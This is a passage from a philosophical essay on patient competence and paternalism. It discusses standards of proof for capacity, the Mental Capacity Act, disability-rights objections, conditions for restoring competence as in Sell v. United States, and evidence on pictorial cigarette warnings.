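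Culver and Gert's solution is to overrule some competent patients. They describe a severely depressed man who understands his condition and the proposed electroconvulsive therapy, but refuses treatment, food and drink because he wants to die. If his mood lifted slightly and he agreed, nobody would question his competence. They conclude that his doctors may treat him because his refusal is seriously irrational, meaning that it would bring death or serious permanent injury without benefiting anyone. They would accept any reason for refusing that a significant group of competent people considers adequate, so their rule would let most unusual patients refuse. They would also overrule a patient who refuses the same therapy out of fear. They count him as competent in this article, although Hawkins and Charland's account of their view says they do not.

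This is hard paternalism, though it is narrow and openly acknowledged. A soft paternalist might reply that the depression has damaged the man's ability to appreciate that he could enjoy life again. That could be true, but his doctors would need evidence beyond his refusal.

### More evidence instead of more ability

The 12 publications that would require only more evidence offer a way to avoid the problem with Joe. On their view, he needs the same ability whatever he decides, but the judge must be surer that he has it when a mistake would be more serious. Pugh defends a version of this view with an example from the code of practice for the English Mental Capacity Act 2005. Elliot, who has recently moved into a care home, breaks his leg and tells the hospital staff that he won't go back to the home. The nurses fear that he is depressed and doesn't understand the dangers of living alone.

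Pugh would have the nurses investigate further. A specialist in old-age psychiatry might find that Elliot is not depressed, which would prevent the nurses from wrongly overruling him. His daughter might tell them that he had always wanted to live in the care home, which would be a reason to talk to him again before accepting his refusal. The nurses would learn more either way, and Elliot wouldn't need any more decision-making ability to refuse than he would to agree to go back.

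Wilks objects that the two approaches are equivalent, because a teacher who sets an easier exam has in effect lowered the standard for passing. Pugh replies that a student can pass an easy exam without having learned the material. The teacher can correct this error by setting a better exam, without changing her idea of what students should know. In the same way, a doctor can improve an assessment without changing what counts as competence. But Den Hartogh's question remains, because Pugh leaves open exactly which abilities self-rule requires and so does not say where the fixed threshold lies.

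### A calculation

Expected costs can show how sure Joe's doctors need to be. Let p be the probability that he is incompetent, H the harm that treatment would avert, and W the wrong of overriding him if he is competent. If the doctors accept his refusal, their mistake costs H when he is incompetent, so the expected cost is pH. If they treat him against his will, their mistake costs W when he is competent, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. Treating him has the lower expected cost when

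pH > (1 − p)W, or p > W/(H + W).

If H and W are both 1, the threshold is 1/2, and the doctors should treat Joe only if he is more likely than not to be incompetent. If H is 9 and W is still 1, the threshold is 1/10, so they should treat him even if they are 85 per cent sure that he is competent. The values of H and W affect how sure the doctors must be that Joe has the required abilities before they let him refuse, but they don't change the abilities required.

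As soft paternalism requires, the calculation gives no weight to the harm a competent Joe would bring on himself. It also assumes that forced treatment does an incompetent Joe no harm, which is too favorable to treatment. If restraint and fear would do him 4 units of harm, the net good of treatment falls from 9 units to 5, and the threshold rises from 1/10 to 1/6.

The choice of W matters even more. Pugh reports that Thomas Douglas argues for a stricter test of refusals because wrongly accepting a refusal usually harms the patient more than wrongly accepting consent. Pugh objects that wrongly overruling a competent patient can also be worse when the stakes are high, since such decisions shape the rest of her life. If both H and W are 9, the threshold goes back to 1/2. A stricter test would protect more incompetent patients, but it would also overrule more competent ones.

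Better evidence can make both mistakes less likely. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Joe is incompetent, and that H and W are both 9. Without further assessment, the doctors do best to accept his refusal, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. If a thorough assessment gave the wrong answer only one time in ten, whether or not he was competent, the expected loss from a mistake would fall to 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The assessment would be well worth doing even if its time and distress counted as a loss of 0.5. With H and W both at 1, it would save only 0.2 and would not be worth doing. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Pugh would examine Joe more closely when he refuses surgery than when he accepts it.

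### Why a right to self-rule resists the sum

Someone who treats self-rule as a right will object to the calculation even if its numbers are correct. Suppose 100 patients refuse treatment, and each has a 15 per cent chance of being incompetent. If H is 9 and W is 1, then by this calculation the doctors should overrule all of them. On average, they would prevent harms totalling 135 to 15 incompetent patients and commit wrongs totalling 85 against 85 competent ones. Each of the 85 could object that the decision was hers, and that protecting 15 strangers did not entitle anyone to take it from her.

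Making W larger doesn't fully answer her. If W is 81 and H is 9, the doctors need to be more than 90 per cent sure that a patient is incompetent, but a large enough H would lower the threshold again. Feinberg, as Arneson describes him, gives no weight to a person's own good once her choice is voluntary enough. On that view, the calculation is wrong to let the good of some patients justify violating the rights of others.

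But a defender of the right still has to act under uncertainty. If others had to be certain that someone was incompetent before stopping them, they could never stop a delirious patient from climbing out of a window. A more sensible view sets a standard of proof that does not fall as the harm grows, and in doubtful cases allows a short delay to find out more. This seems better than the calculation whenever the decision can wait. When a patient will die within the hour, it is harder to believe that the size of the harm should not affect how sure the doctors must be.

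Some psychiatrists apply a similar rule to suicide. According to *Suicide risk assessment*, Large and Ryan propose that clinicians assess whether a suicidal patient can make decisions about her own safety. However high the risk, they would allow coercion only if she cannot.

### The Mental Capacity Act

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs England and Wales, also keeps the standard of proof fixed. Anyone assessing a person must presume that she has capacity unless someone shows, on the balance of probabilities, that she lacks it, so p must exceed 1/2 whatever the values of H and W. The Act does not adopt the scale from Re T, but it does require a person to be able to understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or another, and a dangerous decision may have more of them.

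The test covers abilities similar to the four that Appelbaum and Grisso described. A person lacks capacity if, because of an impairment or disturbance in the functioning of her mind or brain, she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. She only needs to retain the information long enough to decide, so a woman who forgets the conversation a few hours later may still have been able to choose her treatment.

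Before anyone treats a patient as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help her decide. A nurse might draw a picture of the operation, find an interpreter or come back in the morning, when the patient is more alert.

The Act also says that nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. The word "merely" means that a strange choice can still be evidence of incompetence, as Feinberg suggests. If a careful woman suddenly gives her savings to a man she met last week, her bank manager may reasonably wonder whether she is ill, but he still has to find out whether she can understand and weigh what she is doing.

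The unwise-decision rule protects patients who refuse treatment, but it does not help a confused patient who agrees to everything. Doctors may have little reason to doubt a patient who agrees with them. In *Prevalence of Mental Incapacity in Medical Inpatients and Associated Risk Factors*, Raymont and colleagues (2004) interviewed 159 patients in a general hospital and judged that 50 of them lacked capacity to decide about treatment. The patients' own clinical teams had identified only 12 of the 50.

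### How far assessors agree

A standard of proof is of limited use if assessors can't agree on whether a person is competent. Marson and colleagues (1997), in *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease*, had five experienced doctors watch videotaped assessments of 16 healthy older people and 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. The doctors' agreement was 98 per cent for the healthy group but only 56 per cent for the patients, the group that needed an assessment. Kappa for the patients was 0.14, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

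*Reliability of Mental Capacity Assessments in Psychiatric In-patients* (Cairns and colleagues, 2005) found much better agreement. Two interviewers separately assessed 55 patients using clinical judgement and a structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, and agreed with a kappa of 0.82. The two studies differ in their patients and assessors as well as their methods, so we can't tell how much of the difference in agreement is due to the structured interview. Still, the result suggests that trained people who ask the same questions can agree well.

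Assessors can agree and still be wrong, since they can make the same mistake. Pugh notes that there is no gold standard for checking assessments of capacity, so researchers can't simply count the errors. His case for more thorough assessment therefore rests on the reasonable but unproven assumption that it reduces both kinds of error. Nobody can estimate the probability of incompetence precisely enough to justify a figure like 0.1, which is another reason to treat the calculation as a guide to which considerations matter rather than a rule for making decisions on the ward.

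### The disability-rights case against testing

Suber writes that competency is "as much a political question as a medical one", and many disability-rights advocates would agree. Their main legal text is Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006). Under it, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must give them access to the support they need to exercise it. Legal capacity here means having rights and being able to act on them, for example by signing a contract or refusing an operation.

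The UN committee that monitors the convention drew radical conclusions from this in General Comment No. 1 (2014). It distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, which is a person's skill in making decisions, and says that a lack of mental capacity must never justify taking away legal capacity. That rules out a test like the one in the Mental Capacity Act. The committee objects mainly that states apply such tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the tests rely on the assumption that assessors can accurately judge the inner workings of another person's mind. Marson's doctors lend some support to the second objection.

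The first worry is serious too. A man without any diagnosis can give his money to a fortune-teller, but a man with a learning disability who does the same may have to pass a test to keep control of his bank account. Bill Glod, in *Soft Paternalism*, raises a similar worry from libertarian premises. He considers a proposal to have supervisors make sure people of low intelligence take their medicine and eat well, and points out that many clever people skip their medicine because they dislike the side effects. Supervision could humiliate the people it was meant to help, and agencies that profited from it would have a reason to keep raising the standard for competence.

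The committee wants states to replace substitute decisions with supported ones. In supported decision-making, a disabled person chooses someone she trusts to explain the options, talk through the consequences and help her tell others what she wants, but she makes the decision herself. If nobody can find out what she wants, even after significant efforts, others must act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of on what they think is best for her. If her sister knows that she hates hospitals, the sister would have to give weight to that, even if a hospital seemed the safest place.

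There is little evidence on how well this works. Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell (2013), in *Supported Decision-Making: A Viable Alternative to Guardianship?*, found little research on how supporters and the people they help reach decisions, and warned that supporters might manipulate them. Bigby and colleagues (2017), reviewing pilot programmes in Australia, found that participants' reports were encouraging but the evaluations had limited rigour. *Informed Consent in Patients with Aphasia*, a 2026 review of research on people who have lost some of their ability to use language, suggests that adapted communication may stop assessors from underestimating patients. The findings are preliminary because the studies are few, varied and mostly exploratory.

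That evidence supports offering help before testing anyone, as the English Act already requires, but it does not show that help can replace the test. Freeman and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights*, argue that following the committee's interpretation could deprive people with severe mental illness of treatment and so damage other rights that the convention protects. Also, when a patient is unconscious and her sister interprets her wishes, the sister is still making a substitute decision, though by a better standard than her own opinion of what is good for the patient.

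The delirious patient at the window is the hardest case for the committee. He clearly wants to climb out, and a supporter who explains the drop to him may not stop him. If the nurse may hold him because he would not want this when well, she has judged that his present state makes his choice less authoritative, which amounts to a judgement about competence. Dropping the requirement of an impairment or diagnosis seems a better answer to the discrimination objection, because everyone would then face the same test for the same decision. That test would cover drunk Martin as well as a man with dementia, but it would also give officials more people to test, so the presumption of capacity would need to be strong.

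### Do common biases make everyone incompetent?

It is unclear how many people would pass if the same test applied to everyone. Psychologists have found that ordinary adults make predictable mistakes about risk, money and their own futures. The philosopher Sarah Conly uses these findings to defend coercion, in an argument summarized on the Cambridge Blog. People who smoke, overeat or run up hopeless debts often defeat their own goals, such as staying healthy and solvent. These mistakes come from natural weaknesses in human reasoning, so people can't be left to avoid them just by thinking harder. Conly concludes that people should help one another to decide well, even when this means forcing people to do what is good for them.

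This argument does not show that everyone is incompetent in the sense that matters to a soft paternalist. A smoker who underestimates her chance of cancer usually still has all four of the abilities that make up competence, and ordinary optimism is not an impairment of the mind or brain under the Mental Capacity Act. If a tendency shared by nearly everyone were enough for incompetence, the judges would be incompetent too. Conly can reply that a legislator who has good statistics and is not tempted by a cigarette may decide better about smoking than a smoker does. That may be true, but a case for coercion that rests on the legislator's better judgement is a case for hard paternalism.

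Daniel Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, agrees that people often choose badly but doubts that governments often know enough to correct them. Officials would have to know what people are likely to choose, that something else would be better for them, and that some policy would lead them to it. Officials can use psychology for the first and last, but not to learn how much a cigar after dinner is worth to a particular man. Hausman imagines a cafeteria that puts fruit at the front and chocolate cake at the back. This may be better for most customers, but Mortimer has just lost his job and may really need the cake.

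Conly wants to help people reach their own goals, which seems to avoid this difficulty. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, whom Hausman quotes, argue that the same psychology undermines her answer. Suppose a man would pay no more than £5 for a mug, but once he owns it he won't sell for less than £10. Rizzo and Whitman say no theory can establish which price reflects his real preference. If people's choices depend this much on how others present them, an official who claims to serve a person's true preferences may only be picking one of that person's conflicting preferences. Rizzo and Whitman also warn that mild interventions may lead step by step to coercive ones. Hausman takes no position on that political risk.

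Hausman still thinks that officials can rely on rough generalisations, such as the claim that health usually matters more than sweets. These are too crude to settle what is good for Mortimer, but they can support some policies for whole populations. He finds coercion more attractive for seat belts than for smoking, because wearing a belt is little trouble and the law is easy to enforce, whereas a smoker has to fight an addiction. He generally prefers to inform or educate people, or give them time to calm down, when those methods work. So he accepts part of Conly's conclusion but asks for a separate argument about each policy.

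The psychology also supports a less sweeping view than Conly's. Most everyday choices depend on habits that people have corrected through practice, and these often work well without much conscious reasoning. People do worse when the consequences arrive decades later, as with pensions, or when they get only one chance to learn, as with car crashes. Competence therefore varies with the kind of choice, in adults as well as in children. If many people make the same serious mistake, and there is good evidence that a rule would prevent it, that justifies the rule much better than a general complaint about human irrationality.

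A woman who has driven for thirty years may judge traffic better than any regulator. But she has probably never been thrown through a windscreen, so her experience has taught her little about the value of a seat belt. The large benefit and small imposition may justify a law that makes her wear one, and lawmakers should not need to pretend that she is incompetent to decide.

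## When does an intervention restore competence instead of replacing the person's judgement?

Suppose Ruth, a novelist, has not slept for three nights. She can no longer follow a conversation, and she is about to burn the only copy of her new book. Her brother Sam takes the manuscript, sends her to bed and promises to return it when she has slept. He is overriding her, but only until she can decide for herself what to do with the book. If he meant to keep it for good because he thinks it is her best work, he would be replacing her judgement with his own.

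### Four kinds of intervention

Suber describes paternalists who want to "cultivate or restore competency", but these are different aims. Sam is restoring an ability that Ruth had on Monday and had lost by Thursday. A school develops abilities that a child has not yet acquired. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who takes a mind-destroying drug away from a healthy man is preventing a loss. A guardian who sells the house of a man with severe dementia is deciding in his place.

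The case for intervening is strongest when the aim is to restore competence, because the person then gets the decision back. Sam needs to know only whether Ruth is competent to decide and whether sleep will help, not whether the novel is any good. If he is wrong about her state of mind, she loses one night and can still burn the novel on Friday.

A guardian deciding for a man with dementia needs a view about what is best for him, and the man will never be able to tell the guardian he got it wrong. Teachers can't consult a child's earlier competent aims, because she has never been fully competent, so they partly shape what she will come to want. Taking a drug away from a healthy, competent man is hard paternalism unless he is mistaken about what the drug does.

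### Six conditions for restoration

Sam may call his intervention restoration only if Ruth cannot make this particular decision now. This condition comes from Feinberg's requirement that the choice not be voluntary enough and Appelbaum's point that competence is specific to a decision. Suppose Ruth has missed only one night's sleep. She can't add up a restaurant bill, and a night's sleep would fix that. But she knows this is the only copy, and she has wanted to destroy it for a year because she thinks the book is dishonest. Sleep would restore an ability, but not one she needs for this decision, so Sam must leave her alone.

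The same condition rules out restoring people to their old opinions. Suber gives the example of "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim, on the ground that the Methodist would never have agreed to the conversion. The new Muslim does agree to it, and his abilities are intact. Suber allows that fraud or duress might invalidate a conversion, but the convert's family would have to show that either had occurred, and couldn't infer it from the conversion alone.

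Waiting must also risk something serious or irreversible. This condition comes from Dworkin's insurance argument, where he singles out decisions that leave a person unable to make reasoned choices later. If Ruth has the whole novel on her laptop, Sam doesn't need to take the paper from her by force. She can burn it and still decide about the file on Friday, after she has slept.

The measure must be likely to restore the ability. This is an inference from the aim, since Sam can't give the decision back to Ruth if she won't recover. Suppose Sam takes the manuscript overnight, hoping Ruth is only tired, but her confusion comes from advanced dementia and she is no better in the morning. He may still be right to save the book, but he is now making a substitute decision and has to justify it as one. Forced addiction treatment must also meet this condition if its defenders want to call it restoration.

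Dworkin's principle of the least restrictive alternative adds the condition that no milder intervention would work. Sam fails this condition if Ruth would have gone to bed willingly if he had offered to sit up and read the last chapter with her, but he was tired and snatched the manuscript instead.

The interference must last no longer than it needs to. Feinberg's 1971 article refers to a temporary intervention, and the exact limit follows from the reason for intervening. Sam may hold the manuscript because Ruth can't decide, so he must give it back when she can. Suppose she wakes up clear-headed on Friday, but he has driven off with it and doesn't come back until Sunday, when he hands it over without argument. He was right to keep it on Thursday night, but he had no justification for keeping it after she woke up on Friday.

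Finally, Ruth's decision must stand once she has recovered, even if it is unwise. This condition comes from Feinberg's soft paternalism. Suppose Sam photocopies the manuscript during the night, returns the original the moment Ruth wakes up, and keeps the copy. She thinks it over and burns the original. Sam returned the manuscript on time, but by keeping a copy he has stopped her decision to destroy the novel from taking effect.

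### Pope's conditions for overriding competent people

Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, offers a list for people whose choices are substantially autonomous. He thinks others may restrict such a person's liberty for her own good if and only if:

1. there is strong evidence that the other six conditions hold;
2. the aim is to protect her from significant harm;
3. she has little autonomy at stake in the activity, or has a lot at stake but irrationally;
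4. no morally preferable and less restrictive alternative, such as soft paternalism, is available;
5. the restriction is very likely to succeed;
6. the harm it prevents outweighs the harm it causes;
7. it restricts her no more than necessary.

Pope's conditions overlap considerably with the conditions for restoration, but under Pope's, an intervention succeeds if the person avoids the harm, whether or not she regains any ability. No one has to give the decision back to her, either. If a rested Ruth wanted to burn her book for irrational reasons, and losing it would harm her badly enough, Pope's conditions might allow Sam to keep it, but the conditions for restoration would not.

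Restoration must still meet two of Pope's requirements. The first is that the harm prevented must outweigh the harm done. Suppose Ruth will sleep only if Sam gives her an injection with a one-in-ten risk of lasting brain damage. She can't decide, the book is irreplaceable, the injection will probably clear her head, nothing milder works, and Sam will return the manuscript in the morning and accept whatever she does with it. He meets all six conditions, but saving a novel doesn't justify that risk to its author. The second requirement is that Sam have good evidence that he meets the conditions, since otherwise he could meet them just by believing that he did.

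Pope also reports that Feinberg gave up his absolute ban on hard paternalism. Two years after *Harm to Self*, he conceded that a person's own good always has some weight against her voluntary choice, though rarely if ever enough to override it. He compared this to saying that a human being weighs more than a mouse, although a very fat mouse could outweigh a tiny premature baby. By Feinberg's later standard, then, the rule that a restored person's decision must stand could have exceptions, but losing a good book is much too small a harm to justify one in Sam's case.

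### Respecting autonomy or promoting it

Sam respects Ruth's autonomy if he waits until she can decide and then accepts her decision. He might instead try to promote it by bringing about a future in which she makes as many autonomous choices as possible. While she is exhausted, he should send her to bed whichever aim he has.

Respecting a person's autonomy and promoting it conflict when she is competent. Suppose that Ruth, fully rested, refuses a safe operation that would protect her from dementia, because she dislikes surgery and is willing to accept the risk. Someone who respects her autonomy has to accept her refusal, but someone who wants to promote her autonomy could argue for operating anyway, since overriding one choice might give her twenty more years of making choices.

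The Ethics Blog (2013) discusses "Paternalism in the Name of Autonomy", an article on this dispute by Manne Sjöstrand, Stefan Eriksson, Niklas Juth and Gert Helgesson. The blog complains that autonomy used to be a comprehensible right and has become something to search for "like for a holy grail". The article is more qualified, accepting that if autonomy is a value, doctors may sometimes be justified in overruling patients for its sake, but arguing that policies allowing this may be self-defeating.

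Suppose a clinic forces treatment on 20 competent patients a year and so prevents them from losing competence. If fear of forced treatment keeps 30 other patients away, and they lose competence as a result, the policy has destroyed more autonomy than it has saved.

Even a policy that increased autonomy overall would wrong Ruth. Feinberg, whom Pope quotes, counts a person's "future options" as part of her own good, along with health and wealth. Interfering with her to protect those options therefore violates her sovereignty as much as interfering to protect her health would. And if autonomy were only a quantity to increase, doctors could override Ruth to preserve the autonomy of two strangers, which would hardly show respect for her.

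Restoration mostly avoids this problem. When Ruth is too tired to follow a conversation, her choice expresses little of her autonomy, so little is lost if Sam overrides it for a night. Overriding a competent decision for the sake of future ones is much harder to justify.

### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

Mill seems to make such a trade himself in *On Liberty*, where he approves of the rule that voids a contract to sell oneself into slavery. The law normally leaves a man's voluntary acts alone out of regard for his liberty, and his choosing something is evidence that he finds it at least endurable. But a man who sells himself uses his liberty to give up all future use of it, so his staying with his master is no longer evidence that he finds his life bearable. Mill concludes that freedom cannot require that a man "should be free not to be free".

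Dworkin thinks part of this argument is wrong. The law is limiting the choice the man makes today, which he makes freely. Perhaps he wants the money for his daughter's operation, and he may be right that the bargain is worth it. For Dworkin, the main reason to void the contract is to preserve the man's liberty to make future choices. He concludes that paternalism is justified only to preserve "a wider range of freedom" for the person, a principle he calls very narrow.

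Applied literally, the principle is broad. A law degree probably leaves a student with more options than a theology degree, so her parents could claim to be widening her freedom by forcing her to study law. The principle could also justify blocking commitments that nearly everyone accepts, such as taking out a mortgage, joining the army or having children, because each closes off later choices. Suber adds the examples of irrevocable trusts and a drinker who pours away all the alcohol in the house.

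Mill saw that his reasons were "evidently of far wider application". He replied that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept limits on their freedom, though not to give it up altogether. He also thought people should have some liberty to withdraw from perhaps every engagement except contracts about money. Wilhelm von Humboldt, whom he admired, wanted the law to let either spouse end a marriage simply by declaring that they want to. Mill thought other people's reliance on a promise should make little difference to this legal freedom but a great difference to the spouse's moral obligations. A wife who has given up her career for her husband has a moral claim on him, but that doesn't entitle her to force him to stay.

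Writers have also used the slavery case to defend restrictions that Mill never mentioned. In *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, Sneddon (2001) discusses Richard Doerflinger's argument that society should forbid doctors to help patients die because death ends all freedom. Sneddon thinks Doerflinger and Dworkin both value the wrong thing, since freedom matters only as a means to autonomy. He distinguishes shallow autonomy, which belongs to particular choices, from deep autonomy, which is ruling one's own life. If a woman wants coffee and is content to want it, her choice to drink it is autonomous only in the shallow sense. Sneddon would allow others to limit shallow autonomy for the sake of deep autonomy.

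This helps with the mortgage case, because a woman in debt, unlike a slave, still runs her own life. It helps less with a nun who vows obedience. She hands much of her life over to her abbess, but the vow may express what she cares about most. Anyone who overrides a competent choice for the sake of later self-rule still has to answer Feinberg's objection.

Mill's example is also less coercive than it looks. A court that treats the contract as void only refuses to send the man back if he leaves. He can still work unpaid for his master for as long as he likes. But protecting a man from a mind-destroying drug means taking it from him, which prevents him from doing what he wanted.

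So the slavery case does not establish a general right to stop competent people from disabling themselves. A dying patient in severe pain may ask for sedation until death. She is competently choosing never to make another decision, and a strict rule against destroying one's own competence would force her to stay awake. Others may delay such a choice to make sure that it is informed and that she is competent to make it. If they override it after that, they are hard paternalists and need something like Pope's conditions. The case for overriding would be strongest if a young man wanted to destroy his mind for an hour's amusement, though even then others should first look carefully for signs that he is ill.

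### Restoring a defendant for trial

People sometimes restore a person's competence for the benefit of others. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Sell v. United States* (2003) concerned Charles Sell, who had a long history of mental illness and was charged with insurance fraud and later with attempted murder. A magistrate found him incompetent to stand trial. Staff at a prison medical centre recommended antipsychotic drugs, and when he refused them, the staff wanted to medicate him by force.

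The lower courts eventually decided that Sell was not dangerous in the institution but allowed the medication so that he could stand trial. The Supreme Court vacated that decision. It held that the government may forcibly medicate a mentally ill defendant for this purpose, but only if a court makes four findings:

- Important government interests are at stake. Bringing someone to trial for a serious crime is one, but it may count for less if the defendant's refusal means that he will spend a long time confined in an institution anyway.
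- The drugs are substantially likely to make him competent, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that would seriously interfere with his ability to help his lawyer.
- Less intrusive treatments are unlikely to achieve much the same result.
- The drugs are medically appropriate for him.

The U.S. Supreme Court said that cases meeting this standard "may be rare". It also advised judges to consider other grounds for medication first, such as danger to the defendant or others, because these are usually easier to assess. Judges also cannot assume the first finding. *Government Interest in Sell Proceedings* describes a later case in which a federal appeals court found that the lower court had authorised medication without discussing the government's interest.

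Two of these findings, that the measure is likely to work and that no milder measure would, closely match the conditions for Sam and Ruth. But forcing a defendant to take medication for trial is not paternalism, because the government is mainly pursuing its own interest in a verdict. The Court was also considering whether Sell could stand trial, not whether he could decide about his own treatment. A defendant might be too deluded to help his lawyer but still understand what a drug would do to him.

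If the medication worked, Sell would regain some decisions, such as how to plead. He would still have lost the decision to refuse the drugs, and the Court acknowledged that an acquittal could not undo that harm. Restoring competence is therefore not enough to justify an intervention. Even if Sell's doctors had met every medical requirement, they would still have needed a public reason strong enough to override his refusal.

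### When restoration is impossible

Doctors may not know in advance whether someone can recover. The magistrate sent Sell to hospital for up to four months to find out whether he had a substantial probability of becoming fit for trial. A time limit like this is useful outside the courts too, because hope of recovery could otherwise justify holding someone indefinitely.

If Ruth has advanced dementia, Sam can't give the decision back to her, however long he waits. He or someone else has to decide about the manuscript for her. Some of the conditions for restoration still apply: the stakes must be serious, he should use the mildest measure that works, and he must not do more harm than he prevents. He can't promise to stop when she recovers, so someone should check periodically whether the arrangement still makes sense.

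Even when Sam doesn't have to accept Ruth's decision, he should still ask what she would have wanted, not what he wants for her. If she spent forty years burning every draft that disappointed her, that is evidence that she would want to burn this one, even if Sam loves it. She may still be able to make smaller decisions, such as which chapter he reads aloud. If he can't tell what she would have wanted, he should put the manuscript in a drawer rather than burn or publish it, in case her doctors find a treatable cause for her confusion.

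## Do warning labels and loan disclosures make choices more competent?

Sam has to take the manuscript from Ruth because Ruth can't think clearly, but many people who are about to harm themselves lack only a fact. Suppose Lena smokes twenty cigarettes a day and needs to borrow $300 to repair her car. The law may require the cigarette company to print a warning on her pack and the lender to print an annual rate on her loan agreement. She can ignore both, and it is hard to tell whether they help her decide.

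### Mill's poison label

Just after the unsafe bridge example in *On Liberty*, Mill discusses the sale of poisons. He thinks the law may make sellers label a drug as dangerous without violating anyone's liberty, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. He rejects requiring every buyer to bring a doctor's certificate, because that would always make the drug expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. He would let the law require sellers to record each buyer's name, address and stated purpose, but this register is meant to deter murderers, so it falls under the harm principle.

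A labelling law coerces the seller, who has to print words he would rather leave off, but the buyer can still take home the same bottle. Mill objects to restrictions on sale when they make a product hard to get, and then on behalf of the buyer, not the seller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls paternalism "impure" when it restrains one group to protect another, as a ban on making cigarettes does. A compulsory label has the same structure but is far milder. The cigarette company may complain about the cost or about its freedom of speech, but it can't complain of paternalism, because the law doesn't require the warning for the company's own good. Mill also thought the state was justified in restricting drink sellers because they have an interest in promoting drunkenness. A company that profits when Lena underestimates a risk is in a similar position.

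### People who do not want to know

Taken literally, Mill's claim about the buyer is false, because people often wish not to know things. For example, many people who have a parent with Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disease, decline the test that would show whether they will develop it, even though they have a 50% chance of doing so.

Mill's claim is more plausible for poison than for cigarettes. Whatever the buyer plans to do with the bottle, he will do it better if he knows what is inside, and even a man who means to kill himself needs to know he has the right bottle. But suppose Lena has read about lung cancer, thought about it and decided to go on smoking. She already knows what the warning says and would enjoy her cigarette more without it.

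Some ethicists hold that a patient may not refuse information about her treatment, because she needs it to make an autonomous decision. In *Mandatory Disclosure and Medical Paternalism* (2016), the philosopher Emma Bullock replies that the information can sometimes undermine a patient's ability to exercise her autonomy, or make her treatment go worse. Bullock cites conflicting research on women having a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. Information made some patients more anxious, but in other research women who received leaflets did better than those who didn't. She concludes that patients vary too much for a rule that doctors must always inform them. She thinks doctors should sometimes withhold information, but she doesn't think patients can simply invoke a right not to know.

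Her argument matters here because a doctor who forces facts on an unwilling patient for the patient's own good acts paternalistically by Dworkin's conditions, even though disclosure sounds like the opposite of paternalism. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar known for defending mild interventions, gives a related reason for restraint in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*. He points out that people choose whether to make choices, and he would generally respect a preference not to choose. It seems reasonable to extend that respect to a preference not to know, at least when nobody else is at risk.

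The maker of a poison can't ask every customer how much they want to know, as a doctor can ask a patient. The label is justified mainly because it informs buyers who don't know the danger, and it barely burdens the others, since they can look away. This justification weakens as the warning becomes harder to avoid. Lena can tip her cigarettes into a tin to avoid seeing the warning, but a law that also made her listen to a recorded lecture at the till would coerce her as well as the seller.

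A test of understanding would be more demanding than a label. Overcoming Bias' *Paternalism Is About Bias* suggests special shops for products the government would otherwise have banned, where customers must first pass a test showing they understand that regulators disapprove. This would interfere less than a ban, and the test would screen out customers who had not read the warning. But a customer can know that regulators disapprove of a drug without knowing what it does. A soft paternalist should want the test to cover the danger, and should let customers who understand it buy the drug even if they disagree with the regulators.

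### Pictures on cigarette packs

Printed words can tell Lena that smoking causes cancer. A photograph of a tumour may also help her appreciate that the danger applies to her, and this kind of appreciation is one of the four abilities that make up competence. Or the photograph may only make the pack disgusting, so that she smokes less without learning or considering anything.

Mill's remarks on taxes suggest why the second effect would be a problem. He says that taxing alcohol solely to discourage drinking differs only in degree from prohibiting it, because the tax penalises people for a particular taste. A picture that merely spoils Lena's cigarette works in much the same way, though the penalty is disgust rather than money.

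*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest trial discussed here. The researchers randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers to carry packs with either pictorial warnings on the front and back or the usual text-only warnings. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings and Smoking Behavior* (2016), the smokers lived in California and North Carolina, and 88 per cent of them completed the four-week trial.

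During the trial, 40 per cent of the smokers with picture warnings tried to quit, against 34 per cent of those with text. At the end, 5.7 per cent of the picture group had not smoked for at least a week, against 3.8 per cent of the text group. That is about one more smoker who had stopped for at least a week for every 53 who received pictures instead of text. However, the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to more than double the odds of quitting. The four-week trial was also too short to show how many would stay off cigarettes.

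Brewer, Parada and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts*, used the same trial to look for the psychological mechanism. A UNC press release on the work, *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior because they are upsetting*, gives the explanation in its title and adds that the pictures were memorable. According to the systematic review *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, the pictures made smokers pay more attention to the warnings, react to them more strongly and talk about them more, but changed almost none of the beliefs or attitudes the researchers measured.

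The pictures in this trial therefore changed behaviour but hardly changed knowledge. That doesn't prove that they worked only by disgust, because most American smokers have heard that smoking causes cancer and may have had little left to learn. People can't weigh a risk they have forgotten, so a warning could still help Lena reason by reminding her of the risk as she reaches for a cigarette. The trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from reminding people and how much from upsetting them.

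A longer trial by Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*, had less encouraging results. Its participants were about 350 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months, each received cigarettes in packs with graphic warnings, blank packs or ordinary American packs. The graphic warnings made smokers like their packs less and think more about quitting, but did not clearly make them more worried about their health. Smokers who received these warnings neither quit more often nor smoked less than the others. The trial was about a sixth the size of the earlier one, so it could easily have missed a difference of two smokers in a hundred, and its participants were less likely than other smokers to respond to a warning. Still, the results do not support the idea that pictures improve understanding.

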